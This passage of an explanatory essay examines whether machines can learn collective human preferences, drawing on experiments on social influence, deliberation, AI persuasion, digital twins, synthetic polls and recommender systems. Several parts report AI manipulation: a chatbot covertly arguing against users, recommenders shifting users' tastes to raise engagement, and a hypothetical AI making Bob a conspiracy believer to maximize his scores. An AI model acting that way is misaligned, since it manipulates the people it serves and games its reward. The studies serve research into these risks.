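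This happens because some visitors still choose for themselves. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose song A over song B if left to themselves. Four visitors in five copy a randomly chosen earlier download, and the fifth makes up her own mind. If a false chart gives A only 20 per cent of the downloads, the chance that the next visitor picks A is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 28 per cent. That is more than 20, so A's share gradually rises towards 60. In the copying town everybody copied, so there were no independent choices to correct the share.

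But the correction can be very slow. With that much copying, total downloads have to grow 32-fold before the error halves. A chart that began with 100 false downloads would need to reach 3,200 to get A from 20 per cent to 40. The Music Lab worlds ended with only about 20 downloads per song. This may be why Salganik and Watts saw no sign that a longer experiment would have ended differently, while van de Rijt's reanalysis found the worlds converging on the independent group.

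Sometimes the lead of an option that most people like less is never corrected. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, found in several experiments that an option's chances of being chosen jumped as soon as it took even a slight lead over its rival (*The marginal majority effect*, 2024). Suppose 60 per cent of visitors would choose song A over song B if they didn't know which was ahead, and being in the lead adds 15 points to a song's chances. If B leads, only 45 per cent choose A, so B stays ahead for good. If being in the lead adds only five points, 55 per cent choose A even while it is behind, and it overtakes B.

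Gelastopoulos and colleagues found this pattern in matters of both taste and fact. The worse option locked in whenever the pull of the majority outweighed the difference in quality, and rarely otherwise. This finding reconciles most of the conflicting results. A machine could measure both quantities with a fairly small experiment. A society will probably find the better option in the end if it is clearly better. If two options are nearly equal, the society may settle on either, but people then lose little by getting the slightly worse one.

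### Opinions that could have gone to either party

Losing little is less reassuring in politics, where people may come to hate each other over the result. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the American parties could have taken each other's positions on the issues that divide them. The study recruited 4,581 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. Each experiment had ten worlds, and in eight of them participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement.

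Macy and colleagues used 20 statements on matters that might one day become controversial, such as robot lawyers, professional jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had tested the statements beforehand to find subjects on which people had few settled views.

In the simpler experiment, which looked like an ordinary survey, the parties differed by about 10 percentage points on an average statement when people could not see what others had said. When they could, the gap was 21 to 29 points, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. In one world, Republicans favoured the statement about great books and opposed the one about robot lawyers, while Democrats did the reverse, although the two subjects have no obvious connection.

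On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between two influenced worlds picked at random, the parties had swapped places on about half the statements, as often as they would have by chance. The answers of a world's first ten people best predicted how it would divide. They accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in everyone else's answers, compared with about 3 per cent for the views of people who had answered independently.

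This is the most striking evidence for the critics, but the study's design made such a result more likely. People saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a narrow lead looked the same as a landslide. Macy and colleagues chose this signal partly because van de Rijt had shown that errors fade when people see exact counts. They also defend it as realistic, because most people know which party backs a policy but not the percentages. In addition, they coloured the statements red or blue and asked for people's opinions "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Real campaigns do far more to remind people of their party, but a survey that does so in every question is a poor way to find out what they would think without the reminder.

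In the other experiment, people first had to choose one of three explanations for their party's position and then predict, for a chance at $100, which party would be more likely to agree. Macy and colleagues expected the money to strengthen the influence, but the influence weakened, apparently because the extra tasks made people think about the statement itself. More than a third of the predictions went against the trend, and independent opinion became a better guide to the outcome than the first ten people were. Even this small amount of reflection made the result less arbitrary, which offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes that thinking longer would reveal what people want.

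### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people more time to think. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them a balanced briefing, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without joining the discussions.

People's opinions can change substantially. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters met in Texas for a long weekend as part of a poll called America in One Room. Beforehand, about 80 per cent of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the country legally. Afterwards, about 40 per cent did. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

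Discussion seems to change people's opinions less on subjects they have already thought about. In a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had people discuss whether to expand the airport, which residents had argued about for years, and whether towns should share tax revenue, which hardly anyone had considered. Discussion barely changed opinion on the airport but changed it much more on tax sharing.

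Unlike the worlds of the Music Lab, the small groups in a deliberative poll don't usually diverge from one another. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 pairings of a group and an issue, and found no strong or regular tendency for members of a group to become more alike or more extreme. But all the groups in a poll read the same briefing and hear the same experts. The people who wrote the briefing may be responsible for much of the groups' stability, and a different briefing might have moved all the groups toward other views.

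Discussion also helps prevent the voting cycles that Condorcet described. Christian List and colleagues found that people's rankings fitted a single scale better after they deliberated. When rankings fit such a scale, as in the example of the town's toll, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. But people didn't generally agree more about which option was best. So the polls offer some support for the idea that reflection makes collective preferences more orderly, but little for Yudkowsky's hope that it would bring people together. The polls lasted only a weekend, though, which is far less reflection than his extrapolation would involve.

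### When the influence comes from an AI

A machine trying to learn what people want would probably talk to them, and recent experiments show how much those conversations could change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In most of them, a British participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

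| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

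The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It immediately wrote replies of nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, opinion moved most in conversations with the most checkable claims. People were about as impressed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones, and had almost no sense of when the other side was making things up.

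This complicates any plan to extrapolate people's wishes by exposing them to more arguments. Someone who has heard 37 claims about the bridge will often have changed their view more than someone who has heard 12, whether or not the claims were good. An AI could make only true claims, but it would still have to choose which ones and how many to mention, and those choices would affect what people said they wanted.

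Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies had followed people for only a month or two. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Chatbots in those studies had moved supporters of opposing candidates by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, but Donald Trump's supporters by less than four, perhaps because few Americans were still undecided about him.

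*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and similarly found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, all of these experiments assigned people to a persuader and paid them to take part.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with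 21 points for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion on one subject is therefore weak, at least when the chatbot has to wait for the user to raise it. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that AI has shifted public opinion anywhere near as much as the laboratory results suggest.

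A machine in charge of working out humanity's wishes would have more opportunities than these chatbots to change people's preferences. It could raise the subject of the bridge itself, and people might feel they ought to listen because their answers would count. If it talked to them only once, much of the change in their answers would probably fade within a year, so it could ask again later and compare. Nobody has tested what happens if the conversations continue indefinitely.

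### Tastes, opinions and values

Feedback, then, is strong when the options are close in quality or when people have given them little thought. Researchers found this partly because they studied such cases. The Music Lab needed songs nobody knew, and Macy and colleagues needed controversies that hadn't started. Macy and colleagues say that religious, cultural and ideological commitments shape opinions on subjects such as abortion, but they didn't test those commitments. No one has shown that feedback such as a download count or a red font could make people stop caring about their children.

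Critics can reply that deep values may be old cascades. A child in one village grows up believing that a debt of honour matters more than money, and a child in the next village believes the opposite, perhaps because of what a few influential families happened to think centuries ago. Macy and colleagues similarly suggest that present party divisions, which look inevitable, might have gone the other way. Their experiment makes it plausible that new divisions begin as cascades, but it can't show that any particular old one did.

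To find out, you'd have to raise several generations in separate worlds that began alike. The experiments here lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and the participants already had values they had learned elsewhere. Even if such a study showed that the ferry families' attachment to the river began by chance, they'd still be attached to it, and a council could still ask them how they felt about the bridge.

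## Tests of how well people can now be predicted

Even if people's values began by chance, a machine may be able to predict them now that people hold them. A machine making decisions on people's behalf would need to do this, because it couldn't ask everyone about every decision. Researchers have tested how well computers predict people, first with statistical models of how lives turn out and more recently with language models that imitate particular individuals.

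### The Fragile Families Challenge

Around the year 2000, American researchers began following thousands of families with newborns in 20 large cities. They surveyed parents, teachers and eventually the children, and recorded information ranging from household income to behaviour in class. Matthew Salganik, who had also run the Music Lab, and his colleagues later held a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which outside researchers used the data up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

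According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part. Some built their models on theory and earlier research, while others started with as many variables as they could. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that, for the grades task, the teams had 12,942 variables for each family and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The teams then predicted the grades of other children.

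The best prediction scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average grade for every child and 1 is perfect. Its typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than that of guessing the average. The other five outcomes were hard to predict too. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, including the mother's education and how the child was doing at age nine.

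### Missing data or unpredictable lives?

This result could mean that the teams lacked the right data, or that much of what happens to people is unpredictable whatever data you have. To compare these explanations, Lundberg and colleagues split the error into two parts. *Learning error* arises when an algorithm fails to work out the average grade of children whose records are identical. *Irreducible error* is what would remain if it succeeded, because children with identical records still get different grades. A better algorithm or data on more families can reduce learning error. Irreducible error is irreducible only for a particular set of data, and it can fall if researchers record different things or predict less far ahead.

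The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. Some of their stories support the missing-data explanation. Lola's predicted average was 3.04 out of 4, but she got 3.75. When she was young and her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, but the surveys hadn't measured the network of people who helped her. Hennessey was predicted to get 2.71 but got 1.25. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother. Their relationship was far worse than that, but the survey offered no worse answer.

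Other stories point to unpredictable events. Bella was doing well until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles got 1.75 instead of 3.15 because he attended his online school from the basement that term and played video games there. Both events happened after the last survey the teams could use. A machine with the father's medical records might have predicted his death, but it's hard to imagine what data about Charles at nine would have predicted which room he'd study in at 15.

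Adding more variables also makes it harder to find children who match on all of them. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so an algorithm can't look up what happened to identical children and has to estimate which differences matter.

Later studies give each reading some support. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at 11. Together with teachers' ratings and genetic scores, the essays explained 38 per cent of the variation in how much education the children had by 33, compared with 18 per cent for a model with data like the Challenge's. Better data roughly doubled the score but left most of the variation unexplained. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several algorithms explained about 1 per cent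 of the variation in how long people lived. But that model had little more than basic social and demographic facts, so its failure doesn't show that lifespans are inherently unpredictable.

What someone will want in six years depends on chance events similar to those that affect grades and lifespans. Predicting what she wants today should be easier, because she already has most of the relevant opinions and can describe many of them.

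### Digital twins and people's own consistency

A *digital twin* is a language model that has one real person's data and instructions to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known set, built for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They also took a personality test, played games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

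The researchers revised the study in November 2026, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Before a twin answered a survey question, the researchers removed the real person's answer to that question from the twin's data. They also dropped survey questions that closely resembled the interview questions.

| How the prediction was made | Answers it matched (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
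| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4 |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

The last line shows that people repeated only 79.5 per cent of their own answers after two weeks. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have hesitated between "agree" and "strongly agree" both times. It seems unfair to penalise a twin for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. The 2024 version of the study became known for a scaled figure of 85 per cent. In the revised version, the best twins' accuracy of 72.8 per cent scales to 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5).

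However, scaling makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone requires no knowledge of them as individuals, yet it gets a scaled score of 75 per cent. The twins got about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency, which is a real achievement but less impressive than 92 per cent sounds.

A person's consistency isn't a strict ceiling on accuracy either. Suppose a woman can't decide about the footbridge and, on any given day, has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes. Two of her answers will match 68 per cent of the time. A machine that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its scaled score will be 80/68, or 118 per cent. A very good predictor could therefore be a better guide to what someone usually thinks than one of her own answers.

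The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money in the games. Even those given the full interview and surveys predicted no better than assuming everyone made the average choice. Their predictions leaned too far towards whichever option earned the most, and adding information about the person didn't correct this. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, though they collected the data and did the first analyses before then.

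### Five hundred answers, and very little gain

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They compared 164 outcomes with the answers given by these people's digital twins.

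On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 gets an accuracy of 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748 by this measure. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same model with no personal data scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all the accuracy therefore came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer.

A twin can be accurate on average without distinguishing one person from another, so Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations. For each outcome, they checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone, so the extra answers helped on this measure, but the correlation was still weak.

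Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues' twins were based on what people said about their politics, families and work, and were tested on a survey about much the same things. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about subjects that people's earlier answers didn't cover. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found a similar contrast within a single survey of the same group. The twins captured a fair amount of how individuals differed in their support for particular policies, but almost nothing of how they differed on other questions.

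Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in people's answers was stable enough to predict. The same people had answered some of the survey questions twice, about four weeks apart. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only the differences between people. About 61 per cent of this variation was stable, meaning that it showed up both times, and the rest was noise. The twins accounted for about 5 per cent of the total variation, less than a tenth of the stable part.

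Most of the stable differences were specific to one question. Somebody might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and you couldn't predict both from a general description of her personality. A standard statistical method that used the same personal records as the twins, and could learn from other people's answers to the same questions, explained about 15 per cent of the variation. So the records contained more predictive information than the language model used, but probably not most of what made people differ.

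### Pew's synthetic polls

To predict a collective preference, a machine needs accurate totals more than accurate predictions for each person. Pew Research Center, which regularly polls a random panel of Americans, tested the accuracy of such totals in 2026 by building digital twins of its panel members and giving the twins the same surveys.

| Survey | People with a twin | Some of the subjects | Average error (points) |
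|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6,700 | The Trump administration, Greenland, immigration officers | 11.3 |
| March 2026 | 3,398 | World politics, knowledge of the US Constitution | 14.7 |
| April 2026 | 4,981 | Presidential approval, Iran, sleep | 11.2 |

Each twin had the person's demographic details, voting history and 71 answers from a 2025 survey about politics. It also had notes on the person that another model wrote in the role of a social scientist. Claude Opus 4.6 played the twins in all three surveys, answering one question at a time while able to see its earlier answers. Pew Research Center ran the simulated versions of the March and April surveys just after the real ones ended, so public opinion had little time to change.

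The twins' percentages differed from the real ones by about 12 points on average. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports errors above 15 points on about 28 per cent of the nearly 300 questions. For comparison, a poll of ten randomly chosen people has an average error of about 12 points on a question that divides the public evenly. Using different data, Peng and colleagues calculated that their twins' averages were about as reliable as those of a sample of ten people.

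The twins missed a fall in presidential approval. In January, 37 per cent of Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance, and in April 34 per cent did. The twins gave 46 per cent both times, which was close to the real figure at the start of his term a year earlier. They were nearly right about Democrats, but they put approval among Republicans at 88 per cent, when it was 72 per cent in January and 69 per cent in April. Pew Research Center found that the error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions that pollsters have asked for years, where a model might be expected to do better.

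The errors averaged 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults, compared with 12.5 for white adults. Some looked like stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 42 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, but 97 per cent of their twins said so. A government that set its priorities from such a poll would be relying on stereotypes of some of its citizens.

Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6. The two models made different errors. About 69 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Opus predicted 70 per cent and GPT predicted 100. Among Republicans, 74 per cent had a favourable view of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Opus predicted 85 per cent, while GPT predicted that most Republicans viewed him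 unfavourably.

Pew polled twins to see where the errors arose, not to get the best possible totals out of a language model. The researchers limited how long the models reasoned, and they acknowledge that asking a model directly for the national percentage is generally more accurate than polling twins.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a machine predicts how strongly each of the town's 1,000 voters supports the road bridge, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every prediction is off by 20 points, but each is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors for different voters are unrelated. The errors almost cancel when averaged, so the machine's estimate of the town's average support will typically be off by about 0.6 points.

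Now suppose a second machine's prediction for every voter is five points too high, because its data don't include the builder's recent bankruptcy. Its average for the town will also be five points too high. Although it is four times as accurate as the first machine for individual voters, its error for the town is about eight times as large. Averaging over more people wouldn't reduce that error, even with eight billion of them.

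A machine can also get a total badly wrong by making sensible guesses about individuals. Suppose it knows only that each resident has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the footbridge. To be right about as many people as possible, it should guess that everyone does. Those guesses will be correct for 60 per cent of residents, but the machine's poll will show 100 per cent support. Adding up the probabilities instead would give the correct total.

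This may explain some of the strangest results in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). The answer that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them came from 98 per cent of the twins but only 42 per cent of real people. It was still the most common answer among real people, so it was a reasonable guess about any one of them. On the World Cup, however, the model was wrong about the typical person too, because more Hispanic adults said they were unlikely to follow it than said they were likely to.

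You can correct shared errors by also asking some real people. The council could poll 100 voters, compare their answers with the machine's predictions for them, and subtract the machine's average error from its estimate for the whole town. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied how much this could reduce the need to ask people. They found that digital twins can match the average results of experiments and still reveal little about which people differ from the average. With small samples of real people, precision often did not improve reliably.

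The reduction in interviews depends on the square of the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. With a correlation of 0.2, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, even with an ideal correction the council would still need to interview about 96 people to match the precision of 100 interviews alone. With a correlation of 0.59, it would need about 65.

### Where the predictions are better

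Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from a German panel survey that asks the same people hundreds of questions about their work, households and opinions. They tested three freely available models on 183 held-back questions for 500 people. The best correlation was 0.59, and the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent on the scale that Peng and colleagues used. More information about a person improved the results, with diminishing returns. The held-back questions came from the same panel as the rest, so the twins' data often included answers on related subjects.

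Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave digital twins of Dutch people those people's survey answers from before 2023 and asked the twins to predict their later answers. The twins' combined answers were closest to the real totals on subjects such as family, religion and political values, and further off on leisure, personality and social life. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people who answer as most others do. This suggests they would be better at finding widely shared wishes than the unusual wishes of minorities. The three models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, performed similarly. Accuracy also varied little with people's age or gender, whereas in Pew's test it varied with race and party.

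Predictions about groups can be quite accurate when a model starts from a real poll. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group, such as women over 65, had answered. The models misplaced between 3 and 6 per cent of the group's answers. Much of this accuracy came from the national result, because most groups don't differ much from their country. But when a group did differ noticeably, the models usually got the direction right.

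Imam sells a rival model, which he trained on published results from about 40 countries. It matched Opus on familiar surveys but did worse on new questions. He also used it to predict how passengers would react to the closure of a metro line. Given a conventional estimate that 9 per cent would change their behaviour, it predicted about 12 per cent. Without one, it predicted 45 per cent. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is closest, but a planner should worry about a forecast that depends so heavily on whether the model is given an estimate first.

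### What a far better predictor could fix

Several of these failures come from particular models rather than from anything unpredictable in people. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus 4.6 the middle, and a model that learned how real people use a scale could avoid both. The twins also seemed overconfident. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" 16 per cent of the time on opinion questions, and twins 4 per cent. Nearly all the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees freedom of the press, but only about half of real people did.

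Training can reduce such distortions. Park and colleagues measured eight of them, including twins that differ too little from one another and opinions that follow ideology too closely. Giving Opus 5.5 the interviews and surveys closed about half of the typical gap between real people and twins built only from demographic facts. A smaller model they trained on other participants' answers closed about 69 per cent of that gap. Neither approach made the twins more realistic in the money games.

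The models in these tests were already some way behind the best available by the end of 2026. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Pew used Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has replaced with Opus 5 and then 5.5, and companies have released stronger models since. Pew measured its 12 points in early 2026, so a repeat might well give a smaller figure.

But more capable models aren't always better at imitating people. GPT-4.1 did better in Peng and colleagues' test than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. A 2026 study by Marcel Binz and colleagues, cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, found that the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant makes it behave less like people. A company that wants a model to give correct answers has little reason to teach it which wrong answers people give.

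There is also much left to learn about individuals. If a machine knew every stable difference between people in Ahn and colleagues' data, its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.78 with their answers, compared with about 0.23 for the twins. A superintelligence could presumably close much of that gap if people let it have richer records.

A superintelligence couldn't predict the noise, but this matters much less when predicting humanity than when predicting one person, because random wavering and many of life's accidents average out over a large population.

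Events that affect everybody at once don't average out. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026. A machine predicting in January what Americans would think of the war in April would have had to foresee the war, and probably how it would go. A superintelligence might forecast wars much better than people can, but a mistake about a war would introduce a shared error into its predictions for millions of people.

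The people in these tests also gave their answers without first seeing their twin's, so the tests show only how well a machine can predict people who aren't reacting to its predictions.

Yudkowsky proposed that a machine predict what people would want if they knew more, and such predictions are also harder to test. When a woman's digital twin answers questions about the Constitution better than she does, the extra knowledge comes from the underlying model, and she might draw different conclusions from the same facts. To check, researchers would have to teach her those facts and ask her again, as in a deliberative poll. They could do this for a question about an airport or a bridge, but not for one that would take her fifty years to learn about.

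## Systems that already gather and shape preferences

Several systems in everyday use affect the people they model, unlike the digital twins in those tests. They estimate what large numbers of people want, act on the estimate, and then learn from people whom those actions may have changed.

### What a feed learns from clicks

A *recommender system* chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. It usually ranks them by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether a user would stay on it for two minutes.

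Suppose a riverbank resident pauses over an angry post about the road bridge. The system shows her more like it. She pauses over some of those too, gets angrier, and follows two of the people who wrote them. Her neighbours notice that angry posts get read, so they write more. A month later, the system has a lot of evidence that she likes angry posts about the bridge. By then she may actually like them, but partly because of what the system showed her.

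Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar ones.

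Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings vary). They wanted its political tweets less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked ones expressed far more anger, by 0.75. The ranked feed as a whole also left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted in general, but it was misleading for political tweets.

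Asking people directly brought a different problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each participant said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly fell. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have been happy to read. When a participant rated two tweets equally, the researchers also tried putting the less hostile one first. This greatly reduced hostility without hiding the other side, but it required the researchers to decide that hostility was bad.

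The audit captured a single moment, so it couldn't measure the feedback loop. Over a longer period, a feed also influences whom people follow and what they write, which could make its effects larger. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months, they found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party, though their experiment couldn't detect changes in what everybody posts. There is good evidence that a feed can give people political material they say they don't want, but much less evidence that it permanently changes what they want.

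### When a system can change its own score

Rewarding a recommender system for engagement over months rather than minutes gives it a stronger incentive to change people's tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so the system can increase its reward by moving people towards the easier ones, even if nobody intended this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated users. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement made their tastes converge, and one optimized for short-term engagement did so less.

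The researchers compared these changes with the way tastes would drift if the system recommended things at random. When they penalised a recommender for departing from this drift, it still got engagement without manipulating its users. But the penalty doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so it would also count against a system that introduced someone to opera, even if she was grateful for it. And since the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such systems have an incentive to do, not how much they do it to real people.

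In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what a system should aim for if it can change the person it serves. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first at minus 100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at plus 100. After three rounds the total is plus 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at the time he gives them will make him a believer. Bob would have refused this beforehand but approves of it afterwards.

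They compared eight possible aims and found a fault in every one.

| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The person she ends up as | Any influence is fine if she approves afterwards |
| The person she was at the start | Her early views get locked in |
| The person she'd have become without the system | It can't help her do better than that |
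| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One "correct" version of her | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version of her, none of whom may lose out | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Sticking to a person's original wishes can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI encourages him, he'll become one and hate it, but an AI that follows his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway.

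Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition with the plans that trust one correct version of a person. They assume that the AI already knows how Bob would judge everything in each state of mind, and how each action would change him. The difficulty remains even with this knowledge, so a superintelligence would face the same choice among the eight aims. The framework could be extended to a society, with its changing collective preferences in place of Bob's.

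They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without such a theory. A good teacher changes what her pupils want, and most of them are glad later. But Bob the believer is glad too, so being glad later can't be what makes the teacher's influence acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers regulate how AI changes people's preferences, so that the changes are well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. That is more realistic than aiming at a fixed ranking, but a system that talks to people every day could also change what they endorse on reflection.

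### Notes that opposing camps find helpful

X also looks for agreement among its users through Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. X attaches a note to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called *bridging*.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for a predicted rating, which is the sum of a baseline shared by all ratings, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. The program estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to declare a viewpoint. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that if one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoints account for most of the pattern and the note's helpfulness score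 stays low. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

Say someone in the town posts that the road bridge will triple the traffic, and 80 traders and 20 riverbank residents rate two notes on the post. One note calls the bridge's opponents snobs, and the other links to the council's traffic survey.

| Note | Traders who find it helpful | Residents who find it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness score |
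|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only snobs oppose the bridge" | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.30 |
| Link to the traffic survey | 70% | 60% | 68% | 0.45 |

To get the scores, put the traders' viewpoint at +1 and the residents' at −1, treat everyone as equally generous, and set the general mood at 0.20. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two camps' approval, minus 0.20. For the insult, that is 0.50 minus 0.20. A simple majority would choose the insult, but the formula chooses the survey. (The real program also penalises large numbers, and penalises large helpfulness scores more heavily than large viewpoints, so it is reluctant to call a note helpful when viewpoints could explain the ratings.)

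This aggregation rule reflects a choice to give the 20 residents as much weight as the 80 traders. That suits corrections, because a note that one side rejects will persuade few of the people who need it. If the rule were used to decide about the bridge, it would give a small group something close to a veto.

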